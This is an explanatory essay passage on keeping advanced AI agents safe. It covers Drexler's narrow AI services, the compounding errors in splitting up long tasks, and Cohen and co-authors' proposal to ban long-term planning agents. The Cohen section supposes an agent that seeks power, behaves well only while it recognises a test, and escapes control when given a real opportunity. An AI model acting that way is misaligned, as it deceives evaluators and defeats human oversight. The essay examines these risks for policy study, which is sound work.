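In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler described another way to get long projects done. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. No single service needs to have the finished project as its goal. For a bridge, one service might propose designs, another might look for faults in them and a third might estimate costs, while people decide what to build.

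This resembles how OpenAI describes its own research, where people remain central and agents take on tasks that would otherwise take someone hours. The agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The main drawback is that many long tasks don't divide well. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. If a fresh service takes over every few hours, it has to rely on its predecessor's notes, and the more complete those notes are, the more the series resembles one long-running agent.

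Errors also accumulate. If a project consists of ten tasks of two to four hours and agents succeed at each 46% of the time independently, they will complete all ten without help about once in 2,400 attempts. Someone therefore has to check the work between tasks and have the failures redone. These checks provide much of the arrangement's safety, but they use up the human time customers hoped to save. Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that, for reasons like this, economic competition would favour systems that act for themselves over those that only advise.

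If developers have another AI system divide and check the work, that system has to keep track of the whole project. Long-term goals would then most naturally form there, even if every service under it were strictly limited.

### Barring long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI, later proposed that governments restrict far-sighted agents by law. He made the case with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a long period.

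Cohen and his co-authors start from the premise that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has an incentive to seek power in order to secure its reward permanently. They then argue that testing can't establish that such an agent is safe. If it can recognise a test, it has reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test realistic enough to fool it might give it a real opportunity to escape control. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Because nobody could safely measure the capability of a finished agent, they want regulators to estimate what resources it would take to produce a dangerous one, and to control those resources.

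The proposal is attractive partly because developers choose an agent's training horizon and can document it. An inspector can read a discount factor or an episode length in the training code, whereas nobody can yet read an agent's goals reliably. However, an agent trained on ten-minute episodes may learn a goal with no time limit, as in Carlsmith's example of the gold coins, and a rule about training horizons would still permit that agent. Such a rule would also be hard to apply to non-myopic approval, where γ is 0 but the agent learns to carry out plans that run for months. Regulators could instead use the length of task an agent can complete, but that would cover agents that don't care about anything after the task ends.

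They would also have to decide what counts as long. An agent that works several times faster than people can fit a month of human work into a few days, so a limit in calendar time would become looser as agents got faster. A strict rule would forbid agents similar to the ones companies most want to sell, and a government that enforced it alone would risk its own companies losing business to those elsewhere.

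Later rules have given planning horizon a smaller role. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that developers of the most advanced models should consider when they assess systemic risks. California's frontier AI law, passed the same year, determines which models it covers by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither limits how long an agent's training episodes can be.
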